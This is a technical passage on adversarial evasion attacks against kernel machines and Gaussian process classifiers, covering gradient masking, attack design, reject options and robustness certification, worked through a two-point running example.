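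To see what such steps do to an image, the authors trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to distinguish 3s from 7s, then attacked a correctly classified 3. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. They capped the total change at 5,000 levels, which would be 6.4 levels per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels.

They show the image when the SVM first classifies it as a 7 and again after 500 steps. Both images only weakly resemble a 7. In *AdversariaLib*, Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) present a version of the same attack, also showing the image when its classification first changes and after further steps, but they report no resemblance at all.

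This happens because the SVM only has to separate 3s from 7s, and its boundary is a flat surface that extends far beyond the images of either digit. An image that has lost enough of what counted in favour of a 3 is classified as a 7, even if it hasn't gained the shape of one. The later steps add no new information about the model because they follow the same gradient, enlarging the same change until pixels reach black or white.

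In a second run the authors added their reward for similarity to known examples, the density term, with real 7s as the examples. The attack then minimises

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h)

The sum runs over n images classified as 7s, and ‖x − xᵢ‖₁ is the total pixel difference. The parameter h sets how far each image's influence extends, and λ sets the term's strength. With λ = 10, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and f fell more slowly than without the term.

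The density term has the form of a kernel machine centred on 7s, so its gradient pulls the image towards 7s whatever the SVM has learned. This image therefore doesn't show that the SVM had learned the shape of a 7. The image made with λ = 0 is the better guide to the SVM's weights, while the image made with λ = 10 shows whether the SVM also makes mistakes on inputs closer to real data. The demonstration used a single 3, so it doesn't measure how common the effect is.

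### Keyword counts in malicious PDF files

Each input feature of the PDF detectors is the count of a named keyword, so we can name the features that a perturbation changes. Biggio and colleagues used about 100 of these counts and a set of 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, which they split at random into training and test halves five times. In most cases, the attack on the linear SVM began with the same keyword, Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing over the web. Across the experiments, the keywords changed most often also included those for comments and page layout.

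These keywords occur mainly in legitimate files, and adding them does not make a malicious file harmless. The detectors had learned this correlation from the training data, so a high keyword count could offset evidence of malice. The paper questions whether a detector can work reliably from this kind of structural information alone. The Gaussian SVMs were harder to evade than the linear ones with a given number of added keywords, but attacks also succeeded against them.

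Since the attack could only add keywords, the list of changed keywords would omit any keyword that strongly indicated malice, even if the detectors relied on it. Every perturbation reflects the attacker's constraints as well as the model, so an analyst who wants to know all the features the model uses should also examine the unconstrained gradient.

### One direction for all inputs, or one for each

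A linear support vector machine has one list of weights that determines how it responds to any change in the input. With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient varies from input to input, which is how the chemical model could respond to epoxides in most compounds but not in steroids. An analyst can trace each gradient to the support vectors that contribute most to it.

The precision determines how many support vectors matter. We can refit the running example with other kernels while keeping the coefficients +1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (2, 0). For the linear kernel, an offset of 2 puts the boundary at x₁ = 1, the same as for the Gaussian machines. All the machines in the table then assign the same class to every input, but their gradients at (0.5, 0.5) differ.

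| Kernel | Gradient at (0.5, 0.5) | Second slope divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Gaussian, g = 0.01 | (−0.0392, −0.0002) | 0.005 |
| Gaussian, g = 0.5 | (−0.819, −0.246) | 0.30 |
| Gaussian, g = 4 | (−0.542, −0.541) | 1.00 |

At g = 4, the example at (2, 0) is too far away to contribute, and the gradient points towards the example at (0, 0). The two coordinates then seem equally important, although only the first affects the class. At g = 0.01, both examples contribute and the machine is nearly linear. Any Gaussian SVM is nearly linear in x at very low precision, because its similarities are close to 1 − g‖x − xᵢ‖² and its coefficients sum to zero, so the terms in ‖x‖² cancel.

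Su and Li's images show a similar dependence on the kernel. They trained Gaussian SVMs on handwritten 1s and 8s with precisions g from 0.00001 to 0.09, then perturbed the same 1 and the same 8 for each SVM. As g increased, the perturbation looked more like the attacked digit, and it generally showed more of that digit than of the target class. The table suggests a reason, though Su and Li do not test it. The gradient contrasts training images from both classes when precision is low, but as precision rises it becomes dominated by the most similar training images, which mostly show the attacked digit.

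The pattern was similar with polynomial kernels, where a higher degree made the perturbation of an 8 or a 9 look more like the original digit. The scale factor on the inner product had a smaller effect. These are visual comparisons of a few digits, but they show that a perturbation's appearance depends on the kernel's settings as well as on the data.

Averaging gradients over many inputs ranks the input features overall, but slopes with opposite signs cancel. In the running example, the second slope is −0.246 at (0.5, 0.5) and +0.246 at (0.5, −0.5), so they average to zero. The average gradient outer product (AGOP), the average of the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs, avoids this because its diagonal entries are averages of squared slopes, which cannot cancel.

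### Sensitivity is not contribution

A gradient shows how the output would change if the input changed slightly, not how much each input feature contributes to the current output. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) makes this distinction for neural networks and calls plain gradients local importance tendencies rather than attributions. The same distinction applies equally to kernel machines.

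The mismatch between the slopes of f and the features that determine the class is clearest where f is at its maximum. In the running example, f reaches its highest value, 0.891, at about (−0.20, 0). Both slopes are zero there, although the first coordinate determines the class. Baehrens and colleagues describe the same problem at the centre of a cluster with clusters of the other class on either side. They suggest using second derivatives, which measure curvature. At (−0.20, 0) the curvature of f is −1.28 along the first coordinate and −0.89 along the second. These values rank the coordinates correctly but still give the second one considerable weight. Curvature also doesn't show whether increasing or decreasing a coordinate would lead to the other class, and it is zero where the function is completely flat.

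A gradient can also point toward a region without data. At (4, 0), the running example predicts the negative class, with f = −0.135, and f rises as the first coordinate increases. Following the gradient moves the input right, away from both training examples and the boundary, and f approaches zero without reaching it. The gradient is correct, but it reflects the Gaussian kernel's decay with distance rather than a difference between the classes. A perturbation that ends in such a region reveals more about how the classifier extrapolates than about the features that separate real inputs.

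SmoothGrad, a method from work on neural networks, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. For a Gaussian kernel machine and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the average equals, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a machine with the same coefficients but with the precision lowered from g to g/(1 + 2gs²). At g = 4 and s = 1, the precision drops to 0.44, and the ratio of the slopes at (0.5, 0.5) falls from 1.00 to 0.26. The averaged gradient is closer to what determines the class, but it describes a smoother function than the one that makes the predictions.

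Integrated gradients attribute a classifier's output to individual input features. For each feature, the analyst averages the slope of f along the straight line from a chosen baseline input to x, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two inputs. The results add up exactly to the difference in f between the baseline and x. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends the method because it still works where the gradient at x is close to zero.

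The attribution depends on the baseline. In the running example, if the baseline for x = (0.5, 0.5) is the boundary point (1, 0.5), the first coordinate receives the whole difference in f, 0.492, and the second receives nothing. If the baseline is the training example (0, 0), f falls by 0.372, with 0.291 attributed to the first coordinate and 0.081 to the second. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline.

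Gaussian processes can quantify the uncertainty of such attributions. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves that the integrated gradients of a Gaussian process are themselves Gaussian processes, with a variance that depends on the input. An analyst can use this variance to see whether the data support an attribution at a particular point. Classifiers are harder to treat than regression models because the derivatives of a classifier's output do not directly form a Gaussian process (Seitz, 2022, *Gradient-based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*).

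### Ranking input features by the predictions they allow

An analyst can measure how far the prediction moves as an input feature varies over an interval, instead of measuring the slope at one point. In the running example, changing the second coordinate of (0.5, 0.5) by any amount keeps f between 0 and 0.558, while increasing the first coordinate to 1.5 lowers f to −0.492. Unlike the gradient, these ranges show whether changing a feature can change the predicted class or only the value of f.

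Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, compute the highest and lowest class probability, to a chosen accuracy, when an input feature increases by up to a set amount and when it decreases by up to that amount. To score the feature, they subtract the maximum for decreases from the maximum for increases, do the same with the minima, and add the two differences. A positive score means that increasing the feature generally raises the probability.

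They applied the score to a classifier of handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. For one 3, it marked a connected patch of pixels on the left where more brightness should lower the probability of a 3. Whitening the patch made the shape more closed, like an 8, and the probability of a 3 fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Whitening the patch is a useful check because it changes several pixels together, whereas the score varies one pixel at a time and can miss features that matter only in combination.

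On synthetic data with two input features, Blaas and colleagues compared the score with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model near the input. They averaged both over 50 test points. LIME got the direction of both features wrong. The score did too when the interval was short, but it recovered the correct relationship with an interval of 2.0. On a set of spam emails, where the classifier was close to linear, the local analysis was already correct.

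## When does a failed attack show only that the gradient is flat?

Raising the precision of a Gaussian kernel machine can make a gradient-based attack fail without moving the decision boundary. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradient is tiny or misleading, even though adversarial perturbations exist nearby. Someone who sees only the failed attack may wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

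### The running example at high precision

Raising g from 0.5 to 50 in the running example, with the same two training examples and coefficients, leaves the boundary at x₁ = 1. The values at x = (0.5, 0.5) are as follows.

| | g = 0.5 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.492 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gradient | (−0.819, −0.246) | (−6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, −6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Linear estimate of the distance | 0.576 | 0.014 |
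| True distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At g = 50, the similarity to b is about 10⁴³ times smaller than the similarity to a, so b has practically no influence on the gradient. A step against the gradient moves the input directly away from a, along the diagonal.

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1, the first step changes each coordinate by 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and later steps are smaller because f is flatter farther from a. Reaching the boundary would take roughly 10³⁹ steps. In single precision, a common number format in machine learning, the first step would round to no change.

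An attack that ignores the gradient's length avoids this problem. The sign attack crosses the boundary once ε exceeds 0.5, as it does at g = 0.5. DeepFool also reaches the boundary, near (1, 1), after about 75 repetitions, although its linear estimate is far too small at first.

But rescaling the steps does not correct their direction. With an l2 budget of 0.6, projected gradient descent with fixed-length steps stops at about (0.924, 0.924), the point furthest from a within the budget. The function f is still positive there, although a horizontal move of just over 0.5 would have changed the class. At g = 0.5, the same attack succeeded with a budget of 0.51.

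On the other side of a, the gradient can lead away from the boundary altogether. Consider an input at (−0.1, 0.5). Moving it left reduces its similarity to a, while moving it right increases its similarity to b, and both effects lower f. Their slopes balance when

0.1 · exp(−0.26g) = 2.1 · exp(−4.66g)

which gives g = 0.69. Below that precision, a descent step moves the input right, towards the boundary. Above it, the input moves left and never crosses, whatever the step size, and the sign attack fails too.

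### Gaussian SVMs that resisted gradient descent

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein derived this switching point for two support vectors and measured how precision affects attacks on real data. They trained Gaussian SVMs on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS, and on the Spambase collection of emails. An attack succeeded if the SVM misclassified the perturbed input within 30 gradient steps. More steps would have caused more misclassifications, but Han and Rubinstein judged that a person would easily notice the changes.

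The table shows their results for turning an MNIST 1 into a 2. Its last column belongs to a predictor explained below.

| g | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Support vectors with an opponent within 2/√g (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 99.8 | 90.1 | 68.4 |
| 0.11 | 99.7 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| 0.125 | 99.5 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.5 | 98.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Between g = 0.1 and g = 0.125, the success rate fell by more than half while accuracy barely changed. On USPS, the success rate for turning a 6 into a 7 fell from 92.9 per cent at g = 0.01 to 8.2 per cent at g = 0.06, while accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent. On Spambase, the success rate for making spam pass as legitimate email fell more slowly, from 41.8 per cent at g = 0.2 to 13.3 per cent at g = 100. Limiting the total change and the change to any one pixel lowered the success rates on the digits but did not remove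 the sharp drop. Gradient descent always succeeded against linear SVMs.

The success rate also depended on the direction of the attack. At g = 0.05, every attack on a 1 succeeded, but only 17 per cent of attempts to turn a 2 into a 1 did. The 2s may lie further from the boundary, which could explain part of the gap, but the success rate alone is not enough to tell how much is due to distance and how much to a poor search.

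Han and Rubinstein scaled the steps of their attack so that the pixel that changed most moved by 5 to 10 grey levels at first and by more later. A tiny gradient alone could not stall such an attack, so many of the failures probably came from gradients that pointed the wrong way.

Their predictor estimates an SVM's vulnerability without running an attack. It calculates the percentage of the attacked class's support vectors that lie within 2/√g of a support vector of the other class. Two inputs at exactly this distance have a Gaussian similarity of exp(−4), or about 0.018, so the predictor counts the support vectors that have at least this similarity to one from the other class. It tracked the attack's success rate closely for MNIST 1s, but much less closely elsewhere. For USPS 1s at g = 0.06, it gave 98.3 per cent, but only 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

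In the running example, a and b are 2 apart, so the predictor switches from "vulnerable" to "secure" as g passes 1, even though the boundary doesn't move. A score of this kind can predict whether gradient descent will fail without measuring the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

### Following a quotient instead

Han and Rubinstein also designed an attack for multiclass SVMs with one output per class. Gradient descent lowers the predicted class's output f₁, but in a flat region it often lowers the runner-up's output f₂ as well, so the ranking does not change. Their attack instead lowers the ratio f₁/f₂.

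The running example shows why this helps. Treat k(x, a) and k(x, b) as the outputs of two classes. Their difference is f, which causes the trouble described above. Their quotient is

k(x, a)/k(x, b) = exp(4g(1 − x₁))

The second coordinate cancels out, so at every input and precision, lowering the quotient means moving right, which is the shortest way to the boundary.

Against multiclass MNIST SVMs with g = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded on about 24 per cent of test images. The quotient attack succeeded on 100 per cent, with about the same average total pixel change as in gradient descent's successful cases. It also always succeeded when g was varied from 0.01 to 10. In these SVMs, high precision had kept gradient descent from finding adversarial perturbations that still existed.

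On USPS, again at g = 0.5, the quotient attack raised success only from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. The runner-up's output, f₂, was always negative, so whenever f₁ was positive, raising it also lowered the quotient, and a step could strengthen the current prediction. Han and Rubinstein consider the lower success rate consistent with their view that a wide gap between the classes makes an SVM more robust. The flaw in the attack explains the rate at least as well, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

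A related test gives some reason to suspect the attack. Direct attempts to make MNIST digits look like a 0, whose output was always negative, rarely succeeded. Turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate, so the direct attack had missed perturbations that existed.

Perturbations also transferred between SVMs trained on different MNIST subsets. The quotient attack, run on a surrogate, fooled a target SVM on 65 to 72 per cent of images within 15 steps. Gradient descent fooled it on only 24 per cent, even with full access and twice as many steps.

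These results weaken the paper's conclusion that a less smooth kernel can greatly increase robustness to gradient descent, at least as advice to a defender, because an attacker can switch to another objective. The authors add that they are "not suggesting larger γ induces robustness", where γ is the precision. The two-class results remain unsettled because the attack cannot run on a two-class SVM. Such an SVM has a single output, and the other class's score is its negative, so the quotient of the two scores is constant. If the offset is zero, an attacker could instead divide the sum of the terms with positive coefficients by the sum of those with negative coefficients, as in the running example, but the authors do not try this.

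### Length scale and the option to refuse

Attacks computed on another model do not use the target's gradient, so a flat gradient cannot stall them. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) used such attacks to test how the length scale affects Gaussian process classifiers. Their eight tasks covered malware, spam, forged banknotes and pairs of digits. For each task, they trained one classifier with a short length scale and one with a long one, chosen to have similar accuracy. They then applied perturbations computed on neural networks, linear SVMs and substitute Gaussian processes.

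They expected the long length scale to do better because its output changes more slowly. It did against highly optimised attacks, which search for a very small perturbation, but the short length scale usually did better against one-step attacks that change every input feature by a fixed amount. The caption of their results plot reverses the meaning of the signs given in the text, but the introduction's list of contributions agrees with the text.

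Grosse and colleagues' explanation, based on two-dimensional plots, is that a large single step can carry the input past the other class's data. A classifier with a long length scale still makes confident predictions there, while one with a short length scale outputs values near zero. Optimised attacks stop just beyond the boundary, which is more irregular when the length scale is short. They conclude that changing the length scale only changes which attacks work.

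An output near zero does not protect a classifier that still has to choose a class. One remedy is to let it reject inputs whose output is zero. In tests, this made no difference with a long length scale. With a short one, it helped or had no effect in all but two cases. Both were from a malware dataset with very uneven classes, where the forced choice had happened to favour the larger class.

Suppose the machine in the running example rejects every input for which |f(x)| is below 0.01. At g = 0.5, this removes a strip around the boundary that is about 0.02 wide near the two training examples, and it hardly hinders an attacker. At g = 50, the machine accepts only inputs within 0.30 of a or b, so an attacker who starts in one accepted region must move the input by at least 1.39 to reach the other. This gives real protection, but the machine now rejects (0.5, 0.5) even when it is unperturbed.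 Grosse and colleagues saw the same problem with one Android malware classifier, whose clean accuracy fell from 94 to 54.4 per cent when they added the reject option.

In the extreme case, no input is similar to more than one training example, so the Gram matrix is the identity matrix. A classifier with a reject option then assigns a class only within a small ball around each training example. If no input inside a ball truly belongs to another class, no adversarial perturbation can fool the classifier, but the classifier has also learned nothing about inputs outside the balls.

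*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds on how many input features an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class. These bounds don't depend on an attack succeeding, so a failed search could not distort the comparison of length scales. Longer length scales gave more robustness on most of the datasets, but on the banknote dataset the shortest length scale was both accurate and more robust than intermediate ones. Smith and colleagues think the outcome at very short length scales depends on where the training data lie. There is therefore no general rule about whether a short length scale prevents adversarial perturbations or only hides them from a search.

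### A steep gradient that misleads

A gradient can also mislead an attacker by being too steep. Yadav and colleagues found this in random feature classifiers, linear models on randomly drawn features that approximate a kernel machine at lower cost. In the standard version, the features are waves:

f(x) = θ₁cos(⟨w₁, x⟩ + t₁) + … + θₘcos(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + tₘ)

The frequencies wⱼ and shifts tⱼ are random, and training finds only the coefficients θⱼ. The kernel determines the distribution of the frequencies. With enough features, the sum approximates the kernel machine's output.

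The attacks on these classifiers were projected gradient descent (PGD) and SPSA, the black-box method that estimates the gradient from outputs. PGD uses more information, so it should be the stronger attack. The table gives accuracies without an attack and under attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Each random feature classifier has 50,000 features.

| Model and dataset | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | SPSA (%) |
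|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression, KMNIST | 92.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 89.4 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| Gaussian random features, FashionMNIST | 89.7 | 42.9 | 49.2 |

The black-box attack, SPSA, was far stronger than PGD against the Laplacian random feature classifier. At 55/255, PGD left 59.4 per cent of the images correctly classified and SPSA left 8.0 per cent. Each random feature row in the table comes from a single random draw, but further runs with several draws showed gradient masking in the Laplacian classifiers under both training losses tested, and no sign of it in the Gaussian ones.

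Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernels' frequencies. The Gaussian kernel's frequencies follow a normal distribution, while the Laplacian kernel's follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. Along any given direction, about 32 of 50,000 Cauchy frequencies would be more than a thousand times the distribution's scale, whereas a normal distribution would almost never produce a value ten times its standard deviation.

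These extreme frequencies strongly affect the gradient because each wave contributes −θⱼ sin(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + tⱼ)wⱼ to it, a term that scales with the frequency. A wave with frequency 1,000 along one pixel completes about five cycles within a budget of 8/255. It can add a very steep slope at x, but its contribution to the output only oscillates between −|θⱼ| and |θⱼ|. The slope at x is therefore a poor guide to how the output changes over the whole budget.

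SPSA compares outputs at two separate points, which limits how much any one wave can contribute to the estimated slope. According to the authors, PGD can recover from uninformative gradients over several steps in the Gaussian case, but much less well in the Laplacian case. This explanation fits the results, though they say they have not fully characterised the effect.

The full Laplacian kernel machine has the same frequencies in principle, but its kernel averages over all of them exactly. Away from the training examples, each kernel term is never steeper than g times its coefficient. In the table, PGD is the stronger attack on that machine, so the masking seems to come from the random approximation.

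### Checks that separate flatness from robustness

A black-box check with SPSA can expose a misleading slope, as it did here, but it is much less useful when the output is flat. SPSA samples outputs only a short distance to either side of the input, at most 0.001 per coordinate in these experiments. In the running example at g = 50, SPSA would get the same unhelpful diagonal direction as the gradient from exact outputs, and no direction from outputs rounded to six decimals. Yadav and colleagues found SPSA weaker than PGD on all their full kernel machines and concluded that there was no masking. This result rules out the kind of masking seen in the Laplacian random features, but it is weaker evidence against flatness. Their finding that shorter length scales generally made Laplacian kernel ridge regression more robust is based only on PGD.

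An evaluator can get past a flat region by testing points further away. They can bisect the line between x and a training example of the other class, using only the predicted class at each point, or train a smoother machine on the same data and transfer its perturbations. In the running example at g = 50, both methods find perturbations that gradient descent on f misses.

| Attack on the machine with g = 50 | Perturbation | l2 length |
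|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on f, budget 0.6 | none found | – |
| Bisection along the line to b | (0.5, −0.167) | 0.527 |
| Perturbation computed on the machine with g = 0.5 | (0.502, 0.081) | 0.508 |
| Descent on the quotient | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The transfer works so well because both machines have exactly the same boundary. Refitting them on real data would give them different boundaries, so a failed transfer would then prove little.

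Rounding can also stop an attack. At g = 210, even the similarity to a rounds to zero in single precision at (0.5, 0.5), so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the sign attack doesn't move either. The evaluator should record how often this happens and repeat those attacks in double precision or with the logarithm of the similarities.

One way to test an attack is to run it with a budget so large that the maximum robust accuracy is known. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model assigns that grey image to a single class, so robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10 per cent. If accuracy under the attack stays above 10 per cent, the attack has missed perturbations that exist, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect too.

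If all these attacks fail, only a proved lower bound can show that no adversarial perturbation lies nearby. Smith and colleagues developed both an attack and a lower bound for a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones. They first repeatedly changed the pixels with the steepest slopes, but this often moved the image so far from the training data that the output returned to its neutral value instead of reaching a confident prediction of the other digit. They then chose pixels the same way but searched each pixel's whole range for the best value. Among 470 confidently classified test images, they found some for which changing five pixels was enough, and their bound proved that at least three changes were necessary.

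## How much robustness can be proved from the kernel and the fitted function?

A proof of robustness gives a radius around an input within which no perturbation changes the prediction. The simplest proof for a kernel machine uses only the output at that input, the fitted function's RKHS norm and the kernel's precision. It takes little computation, but the radius it gives is often far smaller than the true one. Tighter proofs use more information about the fitted function and take more computation.

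### A radius from the RKHS norm

Since f is linear in the feature space, with a weight vector w of length ‖f‖, its output changes by ⟨w, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩ between two inputs x′ and x. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

The squared distance in the feature space is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel this equals 2 − 2exp(−g‖x − x′‖²). Since 1 − exp(−t) is never more than t, the squared distance is at most 2g‖x − x′‖², and therefore

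|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2g) · ‖x − x′‖

To change the class, a perturbation has to bring the output from f(x) to zero, so its l2 length must be at least

r = |f(x)| / (‖f‖√(2g))

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the predicted class's output and each other class's output. The smallest of the resulting radii is the guaranteed radius.

In the running example at g = 0.5, the output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.492, the norm is 1.315 and √(2g) is 1. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.374, about three quarters of the true distance to the boundary, which is 0.5. Raising g to 50 increases the norm slightly, to 1.414, and √(2g) to 10, but the output falls to 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The guaranteed radius is then only about 10⁻¹², although the boundary has not moved.

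With a zero offset, |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖, so r never exceeds 1/√(2g), which is the length scale σ. At g = 50 this limit is 0.1, so the guarantee would have been too small with any choice of coefficients. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 on a 28 by 28 image allows an l2 length of 0.88, so this guarantee can cover the budget only if g is below about 0.65.

The inequality is nevertheless the best one available from the norm and the kernel alone, because for any two inputs, some function with the given norm changes by exactly the maximum amount between them. The running example reaches this maximum between its training examples a and b. At g = 0.5 its output drops by 1.729 from a to b, which is the norm, 1.315, times their distance in the feature space, also 1.315. A large norm or a high precision therefore allows small adversarial perturbations but does not establish that the fitted function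 has any. The norm alone is even less informative, since multiplying every coefficient and the offset by ten makes the norm ten times larger without changing any prediction.

For the Laplacian kernel, the argument gives a weaker result. The squared distance in the feature space is at most 2g‖x − x′‖, where the input distance is not squared, so the guaranteed radius becomes f(x)²/(2g‖f‖²). At g = 0.5, the running example has an output of 0.249 at (0.5, 0.5) and a guaranteed radius of 0.049, while the boundary is still 0.5 away. Adding up the steepest possible slopes of the two kernel terms gives a guaranteed radius of 0.249, five times as large.

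The kernels' order by measured robustness is the reverse of their order by guarantee, so comparing two guarantees is a poor way to predict which machine is more robust. Yadav and colleagues tested the Matérn family, which runs from the Laplacian to the Gaussian kernel as a smoothness parameter increases. Under projected gradient descent attacks, robust accuracy fell as smoothness increased on three of four image datasets and showed no clear pattern on the fourth.

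### Slopes near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use the slope of f near the input instead of the norm of f. If L is an upper bound on the length of the gradient within a ball of radius R around x, a perturbation that stays in the ball changes the output by at most L times its own length. So no perturbation shorter than both R and |f(x)|/L can change the class. A larger ball raises the first limit but may include steeper parts of f, which would lower the second, so they search for the R that maximizes the smaller of the two. For an l-infinity budget, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries replaces its length.

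The remaining task is to find L. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared length of the gradient is a sum over all pairs of training examples. Hein and Andriushchenko bound each pair's term separately and add the bounds. Each term may reach its maximum at a different point of the ball, so the total can greatly exceed the true maximum of the sum. They call the resulting bound "not very tight".

The table compares this bound with the norm guarantee for the running example. The third row uses the exact steepest slope in the ball, which is easy to find in two dimensions but not in hundreds.

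| Basis of the guarantee | Radius at g = 0.5 | Radius at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | 0.374 | 10⁻¹² |
| Local slope, bounded pair by pair | 0.329 | 0.008 |
| Local slope, exact | 0.428 | 0.008 |
| True distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At g = 0.5, bounding the pairs separately weakens the guarantee more than the local view strengthens it. At g = 50, the local view improves the guarantee by almost ten orders of magnitude, because f is both tiny and nearly flat near the input. The radius is still only 0.008, because the slope grows so quickly towards a that the ball has to stay small. Perturbations in that direction raise f and cannot change the class, but a bound on the gradient's length doesn't account for its direction.

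On MNIST, with 60,000 training images, the sum has 3.6 billion pairs for each test image, so Hein and Andriushchenko could compute it only for their best settings. They obtained weaker guarantees than for neural networks with one hidden layer, and attributed this mostly to the loose bound. Their example images support this explanation. The perturbations that changed the kernel machines' predictions usually altered the digit so much that the new class made sense, while many of those that changed the networks' predictions left the original digit plainly visible.

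### Bounds on the output over a region

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a tool that bounds the output directly. Given a region of permitted inputs, such as all those within an l-infinity budget, SAVer calculates an interval guaranteed to contain every value of f in that region. If the interval lies on one side of zero, no perturbation in the region can change the predicted class. If it includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

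The simplest version calculates with intervals throughout. In the running example, with each coordinate between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, the squared distance to a is at most 2(0.5 + ε)², and the squared distance to b is at least (1.5 − ε)² + (0.5 − ε)². The first bound is smaller than the second for every ε below 1/3, so every input in the region is then closer to a than to b, and the prediction stays positive.

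The proof uses only the order of the two similarities, not their sizes, so it gives a radius of 0.333 whether the precision g is 0.5 or 50. The same argument does not work for a machine with many support vectors, because the sizes of the similarities then affect the weighted sum.

The gap between 0.333 and 0.5 arises because the calculation treats the second coordinate as 0.5 + ε in the distance to a and as 0.5 − ε in the distance to b, which is impossible for a single input. Ranzato and Zanella lessen this error by using reduced affine forms, in which each coordinate is its original value plus a symbol for its perturbation. The same symbol appears in every support vector's term, so equal and opposite effects can cancel. One further symbol represents the combined errors from nonlinear steps such as squaring.

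Their example is an SVM with four support vectors and a quadratic kernel, evaluated at the input (5, 1) with an l-infinity budget of 1. Interval arithmetic places the output between −9.23 and 12.74, a range that includes both signs and so cannot prove that the class stays the same. The affine form places it between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the class cannot change. Both calculations use the same SVM and budget, so interval arithmetic fails here only because of the method.

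For a linear SVM, plain interval arithmetic gives exact bounds if the support vectors are first combined into a single weight vector, because each coordinate then appears only once. The lowest output within the budget is f(x) minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With more than two classes, SAVer checks every pair of classes and counts the votes. An inconclusive pair widens the range of possible vote counts for both classes, which can make the overall result inconclusive.

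Ranzato and Zanella report that SAVer proved robustness for a high percentage of MNIST test images, significantly more than DeepPoly, a comparable tool, proved for neural networks. Each percentage is a lower limit on the share of images whose class cannot change. The difference may come from the models or from how much precision each tool loses, so it doesn't by itself show that the SVMs were more robust.

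*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) uses a different method for the same kind of check. The Lagrangian dual gives a lower bound on the minimum of f over a region, so a positive bound would prove that f stays positive there.

### Splitting the region

Splitting the region and checking each part can often resolve an inconclusive interval. In the running example, the interval check fails at ε = 0.4, where the second coordinate runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It succeeds on each of the three parts with ranges 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.9, and together these checks prove that no perturbation within the budget works. The proof needs more parts as ε approaches 0.5, with at least 25 at ε = 0.49.

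Blaas and colleagues use this idea, known as branch and bound, for Gaussian process classifiers. Since the classifier outputs an average over plausible functions, they have to bound both the mean and the variance of f. To find the lowest probability of the predicted class in a region, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds the mean and variance of f over the region.
2. It divides the possible values of f into intervals and finds the least probability that each interval can have under those bounds. Multiplying each by the class probability at the interval's lower end and adding the results gives a number that the true minimum cannot fall below.
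3. It evaluates the classifier at a point in the region, which gives a number that the minimum cannot exceed.
4. It splits the part of the region with the lowest limit in two and repeats the calculation until the two numbers differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

With two classes, the prediction is safe if the lower limit is above one half. Blaas and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any tolerance in finitely many steps, and the limits are still valid if it stops early. But the number of steps may be enormous, since splitting each coordinate of a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

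They applied the method to synthetic data, spam emails and MNIST digits. On all three, classifiers fitted with expectation propagation were more robust than those fitted with the Laplace method, and robustness increased with the number of training epochs. They suggest that a more accurate approximation of the Gaussian process makes the classifier more robust. Classifiers with the same form of kernel and the same training data can therefore differ in robustness.

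### Guarantees for inputs not yet seen

Each of these proofs starts from a particular input and has to be repeated for the next one. Smith and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds across the whole input domain. It limits how much the output can change when an attacker alters a given number of input features by any amount.

For each input feature, one method slices the domain and bounds how much each kernel term can rise along a path in that feature's direction. Combining these bounds gives an upper bound on how much f can rise when that feature changes. The sum of the n largest feature bounds limits how much an attacker can raise f by changing n features. If that sum is too small for a successful attack, the attacker must change more than n features.

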